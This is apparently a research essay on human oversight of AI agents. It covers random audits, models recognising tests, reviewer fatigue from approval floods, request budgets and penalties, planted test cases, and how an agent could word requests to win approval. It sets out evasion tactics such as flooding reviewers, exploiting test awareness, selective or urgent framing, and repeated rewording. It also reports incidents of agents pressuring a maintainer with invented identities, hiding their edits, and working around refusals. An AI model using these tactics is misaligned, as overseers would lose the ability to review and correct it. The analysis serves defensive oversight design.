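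Lukyanov proves a stronger result for players who consider the future. Under certain conditions on payoffs and beliefs, a long enough silence leads every strategic firm to violate, even though a functioning inspector makes its maximum effort. The silence required can be extremely long if the players are patient, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will occur. The model also assumes that a detected violation ends the relationship, and that an inspector short of capacity audits less often than a functioning one making little effort.

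A steady minimum review rate helps. If shortages could reduce the rate only from 8.75% to 6%, the system would start with the same expectation of 8.2%, but that expectation would never fall below 6%, however long the system went without a review. An audit that finds nothing also helps, because it shows that the inspector can still act. An overseer should therefore consider telling agents about reviews afterwards, including clean ones, while keeping the next selection unpredictable.

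It is less clear how much this matters for language models. A model that starts each session afresh can't count silent periods unless it learns about them from a log or another agent. But agents that work together can see what happens to one another. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) models the July 2026 incident in which AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face, and notes that agents who watched others attack for days without consequence would come to expect less risk. The paper's model doesn't include this learning, so the point is a plausible extension rather than a finding.

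### Whether models can tell when it counts

Random inspection also loses its effect if the system can recognise which occasions are inspected. Most of the evidence concerns evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each one was a test. For each model, they chose up to five questions that best brought out its ability to tell the difference.

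The study's measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models tested from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each did better than their predecessors. Newer systems have since overtaken them, so current models may well do better still.

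A model that can tell tests from real tasks with an AUROC of 0.89 could be considerably harder to deter. Suppose that the strength of the evidence that a task is a test follows one bell curve for tests and another of equal width for real tasks, and that the model mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests. It would then recognise about 67% of the actual tests. If it misbehaved whenever it didn't suspect a test, it would do so in 90% of real tasks but only 33% of tests. With $L = 19$ and $g = 1$, tests would have to make up about 13% of all tasks, instead of 5.3%, to deter it when a task looked real. A model that waited for the tasks that looked most clearly real would be even harder to deter.

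Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so if the models answered honestly, the scores are closer to an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's own traffic. The style of the model that wrote a transcript also affected the ratings, accounting for about 11% of the variation in one experiment.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only 5 of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, and a later study in which saying that a task looked like a test had little effect on behaviour. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions and removing that reasoning could increase them. The effect seems small for most models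 studied, but it has appeared in tests for covert actions, which an overseer would most want to catch.

Evaluators already treat models' awareness of being tested as a practical problem. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that evaluators need access to models' internal workings partly for this reason. More realistic tests also help. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulation of a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Models considered that they might be in a test substantially less often there than in the standard version of the testing tool, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

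Inspecting real work avoids much of the problem of models recognising tests, because there is no artificial task to recognise. A model can still detect that it has been selected for review if the software chooses a session in advance and then runs it more slowly or logs it differently. Selecting at random after the model has submitted its action removes that clue. The overseer will still need artificial tests for dangerous situations that ordinary work rarely produces, and a model is most likely to recognise those tests.

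## Overloading the human reviewer with requests

Escalation thresholds and random inspection both rely on a person to review requests. The calculations so far use a fixed chance that the reviewer recognises a harmful action. In practice, that chance probably falls as the reviewer has more requests to answer. A system could therefore weaken the review of one request by sending many others, even if the others are harmless and ordinary.

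Reviewer capacity is easy to exceed. Suppose a reviewer can carefully read 20 requests an hour and requests arrive at random. In the simplest model of a queue, a request takes $1/(20-a)$ hours on average to be answered, where $a$ is the number arriving per hour. That is 7.5 minutes with 12 arriving and an hour with 19. With more than 20, the queue grows without limit. Seven extra harmless requests an hour can therefore make the delay eight times as long. The reviewer must then keep everyone waiting or read less carefully. A reviewer who is also the agent's user has an obvious reason to read less carefully, because they are waiting for the result.

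*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent systems in real use and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is working. One coding task, such as reorganising a program's login code, can produce dozens of approval prompts.

### A model of a reviewer who tires

How many actions should an overseer send to someone who gets tired? Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, answers with a simulation. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of recognising a dangerous action, depends on the request's place in the session:

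$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr).$$

Here $\ell$ counts the requests so far and $C$ is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches everything up to request $C$. After that, reliability falls by 0.02 per request to a floor of 0.2. With $C = 25$, reliability is 0.5 at request 50 and 0.2 from request 65 onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Of these, 42 were labelled safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. The last two groups counted as dangerous. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and Turan simulated different escalation thresholds. A dangerous action could get through because it scored below the threshold or because a tired reviewer approved it.

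| Capacity $C$ | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, asking the reviewer about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while asking about 64% of actions let 42% through. If the reviewer never tired, escalating almost everything would be the best policy on the same data, because Turan weighted the worst kind of miss 50 times as heavily as a false alarm.

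Extra review can do harm, even though the 125th request still gets a reliability of 0.2, because each harmless request that the reviewer answers early pushes every later request one place further down the curve. If the dangerous actions had been spread evenly through the list, the formula would give about 52% at full escalation, so the reported 57% presumably means that many of them came late. If the reviewer could take the riskiest requests first, escalating everything would do no damage in this model, because the low-risk requests would only use leftover attention. A team handling requests from many agents can sort its queue this way, but a developer working with one agent usually can't, because the agent waits for each answer before it proposes its next action.

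Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and acknowledges that the main result follows from that assumption. The sample of 125 actions is also small and unusual. Turan alone labelled them and chose many of them because they were hard, and two thirds are dangerous, far more than in any normal stream of work. Three language-model personas that labelled the same actions agreed only moderately, with one labelling 87 of them safe and another 45. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to a real deployment. Still, if reviewers do tire in roughly this way, there is a point beyond which a stricter threshold makes them miss more.

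### What paid testers caught

Anthropic supplied some of the missing measurements in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

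The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. Of the 116 commands the classifier missed, the testers refused only 6, or about 5%. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's blocks would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89% to 89.6%.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise. The reviewer in Turan's model also gets worse, but starts at 100% and never falls below 20%, whereas these testers were already below 20% when they were fresh. Overload lowered their catch rate by about 12 percentage points, but they would have approved about five in six of the dangerous commands without it. Fewer prompts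 would therefore have improved the review, but it would still have been poor.

Even the 12 points may not all be due to fatigue. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt's position in the session was random. If it wasn't, the testers who saw it after 50 other prompts may have included more of the people who clicked fastest.

The setting was also artificial. The testers worked in a throwaway environment, and a developer whose own database is at stake has a much better reason to read the prompt. People who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, but this seems less important to me than the missing stakes, because the testers were paid for coding. So 13.6% is probably too low for someone guarding a production system.

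Anthropic had an interest in the result too, because it sells Claude Code and published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The announcement also reports that, among real sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and users who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these problems to reverse easily, though it would be very useful for outsiders to repeat the experiment with developers working on their own projects.

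Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but this is weaker evidence of approval fatigue than it seems, because a perfect reviewer would approve just as many if 97% of the prompts were harmless. Approval rates can't distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one unless someone knows which requests should have been refused, as the experimenters did here. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since users may reject a plan because they dislike the design, not because it is dangerous. Still, the 39% suggests that people who approve single commands by reflex do consider a request when it gives them a real choice.

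### Repeated reminders and rare cancers

Medical researchers have studied overloaded reviewers for much longer. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined the records of 112 clinicians at a network of primary-care clinics in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

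The study compared two explanations. Clinicians might be overloaded, with too much to sort through at once, or they might get used to an alert and stop noticing it. The results mostly favoured overload. The rate at which clinicians accepted reminders fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% with each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. The number of patients a clinician saw in a year also made no difference.

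That last finding doesn't fit a model in which every request wears the reviewer down. How close together requests come and what share of them tell the reviewer nothing new seem to matter more than the total. Repeated requests are therefore a good place for an overseer to start cutting. If an agent asks again for something the reviewer has just refused, the software can answer using the recorded refusal.

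The evidence is observational, so clinicians who got more reminders may have got worse ones, and ignoring a poor reminder is not an error. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit also accepted more of the reminders, which is hard to explain by overload.

A rested reviewer can also miss a dangerous request because such requests are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes laboratory searches in which people missed 7% of targets when half the searches contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* offers one possible explanation, which is that people who seldom find anything stop looking sooner.

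Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the ordinary work than in that session. The two settings differed in other ways too, but the images were the same, so case difficulty can't explain the gap.

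The rarity of dangerous actions is another reason for an overseer of AI agents not to escalate everything. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. If the overseer escalates all 10,000, one request in 1,000 is dangerous. If a reasonable risk score can select 100 actions that include 9 of the 10 dangerous ones, about one request in 11 is dangerous. The reviewer never sees the tenth dangerous action, but can now realistically expect to find something.

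### Why a busy supervisor approves without reading

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over what happens. An overloaded supervisor can keep the right to overrule a subordinate and still lose control, because overruling sensibly requires information that takes time to get.

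In their model, the supervisor learns enough to judge a proposal with probability $E$, and the subordinate learns enough to make a good one with probability $e$. The supervisor's favourite project is worth $B$ to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth on average $\alpha B$, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

$$E B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E),$$

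where $g(E)$ is the cost of informing herself. When she is informed, she picks her own favourite. When she isn't, she approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because a proposal is usually better than nothing and she might choose something worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority over a share $(1-E)e$ of decisions.

Suppose the subordinate is always informed and the supervisor has time to study 90% of the proposals. The subordinate then controls 10% of the decisions. If five times as many proposals arrive and the supervisor has no more time, she can study only 18% of them, and the subordinate controls 82% of the decisions, even though her formal powers have not changed. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the average value of a decision to her, before counting her effort, falls from 0.98 to 0.84 of the value of her ideal decision.

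A reviewer of AI agents can lose control in the same way without getting tired. Suppose approving a harmless request gains 1 point and approving a harmful one loses 200. If one request in 100 is harmful, approving everything unread loses about 1 point per request, so the reviewer has to read them. If 900 harmless requests are added, only one in 1,000 is harmful, and approving everything unread gains about 0.8 points per request. Careful reading is worth at most 0.99 points per request in the short queue and 0.2 in the long one. If the effort of reading a request is equivalent to losing 0.5 points, a sensible reviewer reads the short queue but approves the long one unread, including the harmful request.

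Aghion and Tirole argue that overload also has a benefit. A subordinate who is less likely to be overruled puts more effort into finding good projects, and they show that in one sense the best organisations always run overloaded. That argument transfers poorly to AI agents. A developer can train a model to put in effort without giving up control. The benefit also depends on $\alpha$ being reasonably high, and the overseer of a possibly misaligned system doesn't know $\alpha$. Aghion and Tirole's other suggestion transfers better. A supervisor can openly delegate the decisions that matter little to her, which leaves her time to learn about the rest. Auto mode does something similar when it hands routine commands to a classifier.

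### Accidental overload and deliberate flooding

Most overload happens without any strategy on the AI's part. Agents ask for approval because someone programmed them to, and people respond by turning off the requests. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or that had flaws which would let them do so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. People post such reports when something has gone wrong, so the figures don't measure how common these failures are.

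Anthropic's records suggest that users often turn off permission prompts. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Hospital staff do the same with alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts and found mainly negative effects in 30, including staff who ignored or disabled alarms.

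Deliberate flooding is different because the system sends requests to make the review worse. Turan points out that human attackers already do this to security teams by raising so many alerts that the important one gets lost. Turan also simulated it for AI agents, placing one harmful action after a stream of routine ones. When the overseer escalated 88% of routine actions, the reviewer approved the harmful one 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. When the overseer escalated 26%, the reviewer stayed reliable for about 100 routine actions and then began to fail in the same way. These figures depend on the harmful action always reaching the reviewer, which is less certain when the threshold is higher.

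There seems to be no documented case of an AI agent deliberately overloading a human reviewer with requests. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites Google DeepMind researchers who anticipate attacks designed to cause approval fatigue, but it reports no such attacks. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as a way such systems could fail. The incidents that Zhong and colleagues collected look like accidents or ordinary hacking. OpenAI's long-running model did evade a check on purpose, but that check was a scanner, not a human reviewer.

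The lack of cases is only weak reassurance, because deliberate flooding would look much like a busy period in the logs. One way to tell them apart is to keep the task the same and change what the agent knows about its reviewers. If the agent sends more requests when it learns that one person is on duty instead of three, the extra requests probably aren't for the task.

Training could also produce an intermediate case. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat user approval as a sign of success and train on it. A tired user approves more, so the training rewards whatever the agent was doing when the user was tired. An agent could learn to ask often, or late in a session, without representing the reviewer's fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this could happen but don't claim to have observed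 it.

### Limits and prices on requests

The simplest protection is a request budget. An overseer who believes review capacity is 25 requests could allow an agent that many per session. Once the budget runs out, the software has to hold or refuse further actions that need review. Otherwise, an agent could avoid review by using up its budget.

The most serious drawback of a budget is that an agent that might run out of requests has a reason to save them. Under DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's cost rule, with the earlier costs of 10 for a review and 200 for an error, an agent should ask when its chance of being right is below 0.95. Suppose the agent adds 30 to the cost of each request because it may need that request later. It now asks only when its chance of being right is below $1 - 40/200 = 0.80$. If it is 85% sure of an action, it goes ahead at an expected cost of 30, when a review would actually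 have cost 10.

A limit on questions hinders the honest agent. An agent that is hiding a harmful action didn't want to ask about it anyway, so the limit doesn't hinder it unless it is flooding the reviewer, and can even give it an excuse for not asking. Many models already ask too rarely because they overrate their own accuracy, and a tight limit would make them ask even less.

A budget that counts requests also encourages agents to bundle actions. An agent with three requests left and thirty actions to take will put ten actions in each, and the reviewer may overlook a harmful one in the middle. Limiting the expected reading time would be better, because a long request would then use up more of the budget than a short one.

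A penalty per request is gentler because it never forbids a question. Suppose getting a harmful action approved is worth 200 to the system and wearing the reviewer down would take 40 extra requests. A penalty of 5 per request would cancel that gain. Each request then lowers an honest agent's utility by 15 in total, and its threshold for asking falls only slightly, from 0.95 to 0.925. If the harmful action is worth 2,000, though, the penalty has to be 50, and the honest agent's threshold falls to 0.70.

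The capacity model can be used to set a fair penalty for each request. On the sloping part of the curve, one more request lowers the reliability of each later review by 0.02. If one harmful action with a loss of 200 is still to come, the extra request raises the expected loss by $0.02 \times 200 = 4$. A penalty of 4 therefore accounts for the attention the request takes from later reviews. A higher penalty may be necessary to deter flooding, but it will also suppress questions worth asking.

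The overseer could make the first 25 requests free, so that most honest agents never pay. This allowance would have to be set per task or per user, because a system that could start ten agents would otherwise get 250 free requests. The overseer could also refund the charge whenever the reviewer refuses or changes the action, on the grounds that the request was worth making. But an agent could then earn refunds by including a small, obvious fault, and a reviewer who has just corrected one fault may feel that the job is done.

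A price on requests, like a penalty for getting caught, works only if the agent cares about it. A hijacker spending someone else's allowance won't care. Charging the company that runs the agent is more reliable, but the company can lower its bill by configuring the agent to ask less often, which brings back the problem with budgets.

### Pausing when the queue is full

The overseer can also limit the length of the queue. When the queue is full, the software blocks agents from taking further actions that need review until the reviewer catches up. Review then stays as reliable as it was, and flooding the queue only causes delay. This works only if no request is approved without review. If requests are approved automatically after an hour, an agent can evade review by filling the queue.

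When agents must pause for review, overloading the reviewer delays their work. If several agents share a queue, one of them can stop all the others by filling it, whether or not it means to. Reserving a few places in the queue for each agent prevents this. The overseer can also reserve places for requests with high risk scores so that routine requests can't delay an urgent one, though this gives agents an incentive to make their requests look riskier to get them reviewed sooner.

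Users waiting for approval may be harder to manage than the agents. Aghion and Tirole list urgency alongside overload as a reason supervisors lose real authority, because both leave supervisors no time to investigate. A user with a deadline in an hour and an agent that has been paused for forty minutes will be tempted to switch to a mode without approval prompts. An overseer should therefore treat frequent pauses as a reason to hire reviewers or raise the threshold for low-stakes actions, before users start bypassing review.

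When its classifier keeps blocking an agent, Claude Code goes back to manual approval instead of pausing. The user must then judge the most contested actions, although human reviewers did far worse than the classifier in Anthropic's own experiment. The user is at least not tired from earlier prompts, and may be more alert if the screen explains why these ones appeared. For actions that could do serious damage, stopping the run seems safer, unless the user gets a full account of what the classifier blocked.

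### Planted test cases

An overseer can check how well a reviewer is reading requests by planting some that should be refused, as Anthropic did with its testers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining.

A few tests can separate good reviewers from bad ones. Suppose each reviewer gets ten planted harmful requests a month and takes a break from reviewing after missing three or more. A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful requests will miss at least three in about 7% of months, compared with about 95% for a reviewer who catches half. Ten tests can't distinguish a 90% reviewer from an 80% one with any confidence, and the results apply only to the kinds of harm in the tests.

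The evidence is mixed on whether the tests also make people more alert by making harmful requests less rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including making them work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. The only one that helped was a method using short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also made them raise more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve detection beyond what a second reader achieved.

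A second reader will also miss harmful requests. If two people each independently catch 17% of them, together they catch about 31%, but this takes twice as much attention. They will catch fewer if each relies on the other.

Planted tests also change what the reviewer tries to do. A reviewer whose job depends on the results may learn to spot the tests instead of the harm, or may refuse anything doubtful. More honest requests are then refused, and an agent that learns from refusals will make fewer honest requests. Mitchell and colleagues warn that reviewers may learn to spot the tests, and add that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that an employer could use for other purposes. The overseer can reduce the pressure on reviewers by using the results to adjust workloads rather than to rank people.

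A reviewer who refuses a harmful request from the agent may assume it was a test and not report it. The software should therefore reveal each test as soon as the reviewer has answered. Developers also need to keep test requests out of the agent's training data, or they will penalise it for actions it never proposed.

### Reviewing plans and finished work

If people pay more attention to plans than to single commands, an overseer could have them approve more work in advance, as with the list of forty invoices. One plan might replace fifty prompts, so a reviewer who can handle 25 requests would stay well under that limit.

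An agent then has a reason to write a broad plan. "Tidy up the storage folders" covers nearly any deletion, and a reviewer who approves it leaves most of the later decisions to the agent. The plan needs to name the files, recipients or amounts that matter, so that software can compare them with what the agent does. Otherwise the reviewer can only trust the agent to follow its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to the agent's actions.

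Zhong and colleagues move the user's decision to the end instead. Their file system, YoloFS, lets the agent work freely but keeps its changes separate from the real files until the user has reviewed them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the user could still accept or reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as usual, and asked the user fewer questions.

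This can't undo a leak, because nobody can take back a password that the agent has already read and sent. YoloFS therefore still asks before the agent opens sensitive files. YoloFS also leaves the user with one long list of changes to review when the work looks finished, and a harmful change is most likely to pass when the list is longest. The experiments show that the changes were available for review, but they don't show whether a person would have spotted them. Limiting the length of each list would help, but the user would have to review changes more often.

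Bengio and colleagues favour a further step, graduated autonomy, in which an overseer relaxes the approval rules for agents that have proved reliable. This leaves the reviewer more attention for newer agents and riskier actions. It also gives an agent that wants less oversight a reason to behave well until the rules relax, so that agent's good record is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Random inspection at a rate that doesn't fall with good behaviour partly addresses this problem, and the reviewer needs to check only a few requests a day.

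## Wording a request so that the reviewer approves it

Even a reviewer with a short queue usually knows less about an action than the agent that proposes it. The agent has read the files, run the tests and seen the error messages, while the reviewer sees a command and perhaps a few sentences giving the reason for it, often written by the agent.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. About two thirds were less willing to approve a request that didn't fit the task, so an agent's explanation of how an action serves the task probably matters a good deal. But 62.6% of all survey respondents had doubted whether an agent was doing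 what it claimed.

### How a request can mislead

An agent that wants to delete a folder of backups to free disk space might tell the reviewer that copies exist elsewhere when they don't. False statements are the easiest problem to deal with because someone can check them against a record.

A selective account is harder to catch, since every sentence in it may be true. The agent could report that nobody has opened the folder for a year and leave out that it holds the only copy of some customer records. A reviewer could check every sentence and still miss the problem unless she knew which facts had been left out.

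Claimed urgency changes what a refusal seems to cost. Suppose that approving a bad request costs 200, that refusing a good one costs $c_r$, and that the request is good with probability $p$. Approving is cheaper on average when

$$p > \frac{200}{200 + c_r}.$$

If a mistaken refusal would do 10 units of harm, the reviewer needs to be about 95% confident that the deletion is safe before she approves it. If the agent convinces her that the disk will fill up within minutes, so that a mistaken refusal would do 200 units of harm, she needs to be only 50% confident, even though the deletion looks no safer than before.

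A request can also leave out options. If an AI system asks whether to delete the backups or cancel tonight's release, without mentioning that the backups could be moved to cheaper storage, deletion looks reasonable only because the stated alternative is so bad.

Finally, the agent can reword a refused request and ask again. If a reviewer mistakenly approves a harmful request 10% of the time and judges five differently worded versions independently, there is a 41% chance that the reviewer will approve at least one.

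An agent can do most of this without any strategy. An overeager agent that is convinced of its plan will naturally mention the facts that support it. Wording becomes strategic evasion when the agent chooses it based on how it expects the reviewer to respond.

### Persuading a reviewer who reasons correctly

An agent can sway a reviewer by selecting facts, even if the reviewer knows it is doing so. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. He chooses how to investigate, but the judge knows his choice and he must report the full result.

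The same numbers apply to approval requests. Suppose that 30 of every 100 requests are acceptable and that the reviewer approves a request when she is at least 50% confident that it is acceptable. With no further information, she refuses them all. If the agent discloses everything, she approves the 30 acceptable ones.

An agent can get more approvals by choosing a lenient test. All 30 acceptable requests pass it, and so do 30 of the 70 unacceptable ones. The agent reports each result honestly. The reviewer knows that only half of the 60 requests that passed are acceptable, but that is enough for her, so she approves all 60 and refuses the other 40.

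The approval rate has doubled from 30% to 60%, although nobody lied and the reviewer made no mistake in her reasoning. Correct reasoning requires only that her beliefs average out to the 30% she started with:

$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.3.$$

The agent can't change that average, but it can choose the spread around it. The best test for the agent leaves the reviewer certain about the requests she refuses and only just confident enough to approve the others. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that both features hold quite generally. In this example, the information also doesn't improve the reviewer's decisions, since she gets 70 of the 100 requests right, the same number as if she refused them all.

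If a share $p$ of requests is acceptable and the reviewer must have a higher confidence $t$ that a request is acceptable before approving it, the agent can get at most $p/t$ of its requests approved.

| Acceptable requests | Confidence needed | Most the agent can get approved | Unacceptable requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 60% | 43% |
| 30% | 75% | 40% | 14% |
| 30% | 95% | 32% | 2% |
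| 97% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 97% | 99% | 98% | 33% |

A stricter reviewer helps a lot when most requests are unacceptable. The last two rows are probably closer to everyday coding, where Anthropic reports that users approve more than 90% of Claude Code's prompts. If 97% of requests really are acceptable, a reviewer who needs 95% confidence will approve everything by default, and the agent does best by telling her nothing. Even if she needs 99%, a third of the unacceptable requests can get through because they are mixed in with so many acceptable ones.

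The agent also has to know how confident its reviewer must be to approve a request. Robertson extends the courtroom example to a judge who especially dislikes convicting the innocent, and finds that persuasion becomes less effective, assuming the prosecutor knows exactly how strong that dislike is. If the agent guesses wrong and designs its test for a reviewer who needs 50% confidence when she actually needs 55%, its approval rate falls from 60% to zero.

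An overseer can check for this in later audits. The agent may be tailoring its descriptions of requests to the reviewer's threshold if nearly all refused requests were plainly bad and approved ones were acceptable only slightly more often than the reviewer required. This pattern resembles bunching, except that the reviewer's confidence, rather than the risk score, falls close to the threshold.

### Whether an AI system can commit itself

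The 60% depends on a strong assumption, which economists call commitment. The agent must choose its test before it knows the result, tell the reviewer which test it chose, and report the result truthfully. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this assumption is reasonable in settings such as clinical trials, where researchers must register the design before they enrol anyone.

An agent writing a single request may already know whether the action is acceptable. If it can write anything and the reviewer can't check, it will describe every action as acceptable. The reviewer then learns nothing from the description and refuses all 100 requests. If the agent can omit facts but can't lie, and the reviewer knows it has the full results, she will treat a missing result as a bad one and approve only the 30 acceptable requests.

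Over many requests, an AI system looks more like a sender with commitment. The same model may write thousands of requests, its habits stay much the same until developers change it, and an overseer can learn from the logs how often its favourable accounts are right. The commitment is only partial, because the model can still treat particular cases differently.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) can be used to analyse that. In its model, the receiver gets either an official report or a message the sender chose, and can't tell which. In the approval example, suppose that a fixed test produces the account in 80% of cases and the agent writes what it likes in the rest. The agent can still get 60% of requests approved if the test is stricter and passes two sevenths of the unacceptable requests instead of three sevenths. But if the test produces less than four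 sevenths of the accounts (about 57%), so many unacceptable requests arrive with a favourable account that the reviewer does best to refuse every request.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no form of communication gives the sender a larger gain than full commitment, so 60% is a ceiling. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) shows that a sender can sometimes reach this ceiling without commitment. The sender runs experiments in private and then chooses which verifiable results to disclose. The receiver doesn't know how many experiments the sender could run, so she can't tell whether it is withholding results, but under general conditions the sender still does as well as it would with full commitment.

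I think this model best fits a coding agent, which can run a test suite many times and mention only some of the runs. An overseer can remove the reviewer's uncertainty by having software log every run and show her the complete list.

### What the evidence covers

No published study seems to measure how well an AI system can persuade a safety reviewer to approve a harmful action. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers changed the command they saw but not the argument for it. The available evidence concerns either approval requests or persuasion, except for a single incident that involved both.

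Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners about real approval requests. One was using OpenAI's coding agent Codex in a mode that should have asked for permission, and refused several of its requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner felt that it had worked around the refusals. This is one person's recollection, with no log to check it against, and the agent may have found a route that the user would have accepted. The agent also stopped making requests instead of wording them better, so this is not a case of persuasion.

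Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. They explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Persuasive wording could explain those approvals, but inattention would explain them equally well.

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on a cybersecurity test that had gone wrong. According to its *Incident Report*, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, though nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone.

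AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, most of them from one sustained effort by one agent. The conditions were unusual. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters and allowed internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. AISI is unsure how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The incident shows that an agent can try to pressure a human approver without being told to, but one failed attempt is weak evidence of how often such pressure would succeed.

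The best measurements of persuasion come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at AISI, Oxford and other institutions. It covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after talking to an AI or a human persuader. The AI systems moved ratings about 13 points further than a neutral chat did, and elite competitive debaters moved them 8.3 points further. In a later experiment, AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did.

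Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. It still moved opinions by roughly 10 points.

People mostly failed to notice false claims, which is the more worrying result for an overseer. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up ($r = 0.05$).

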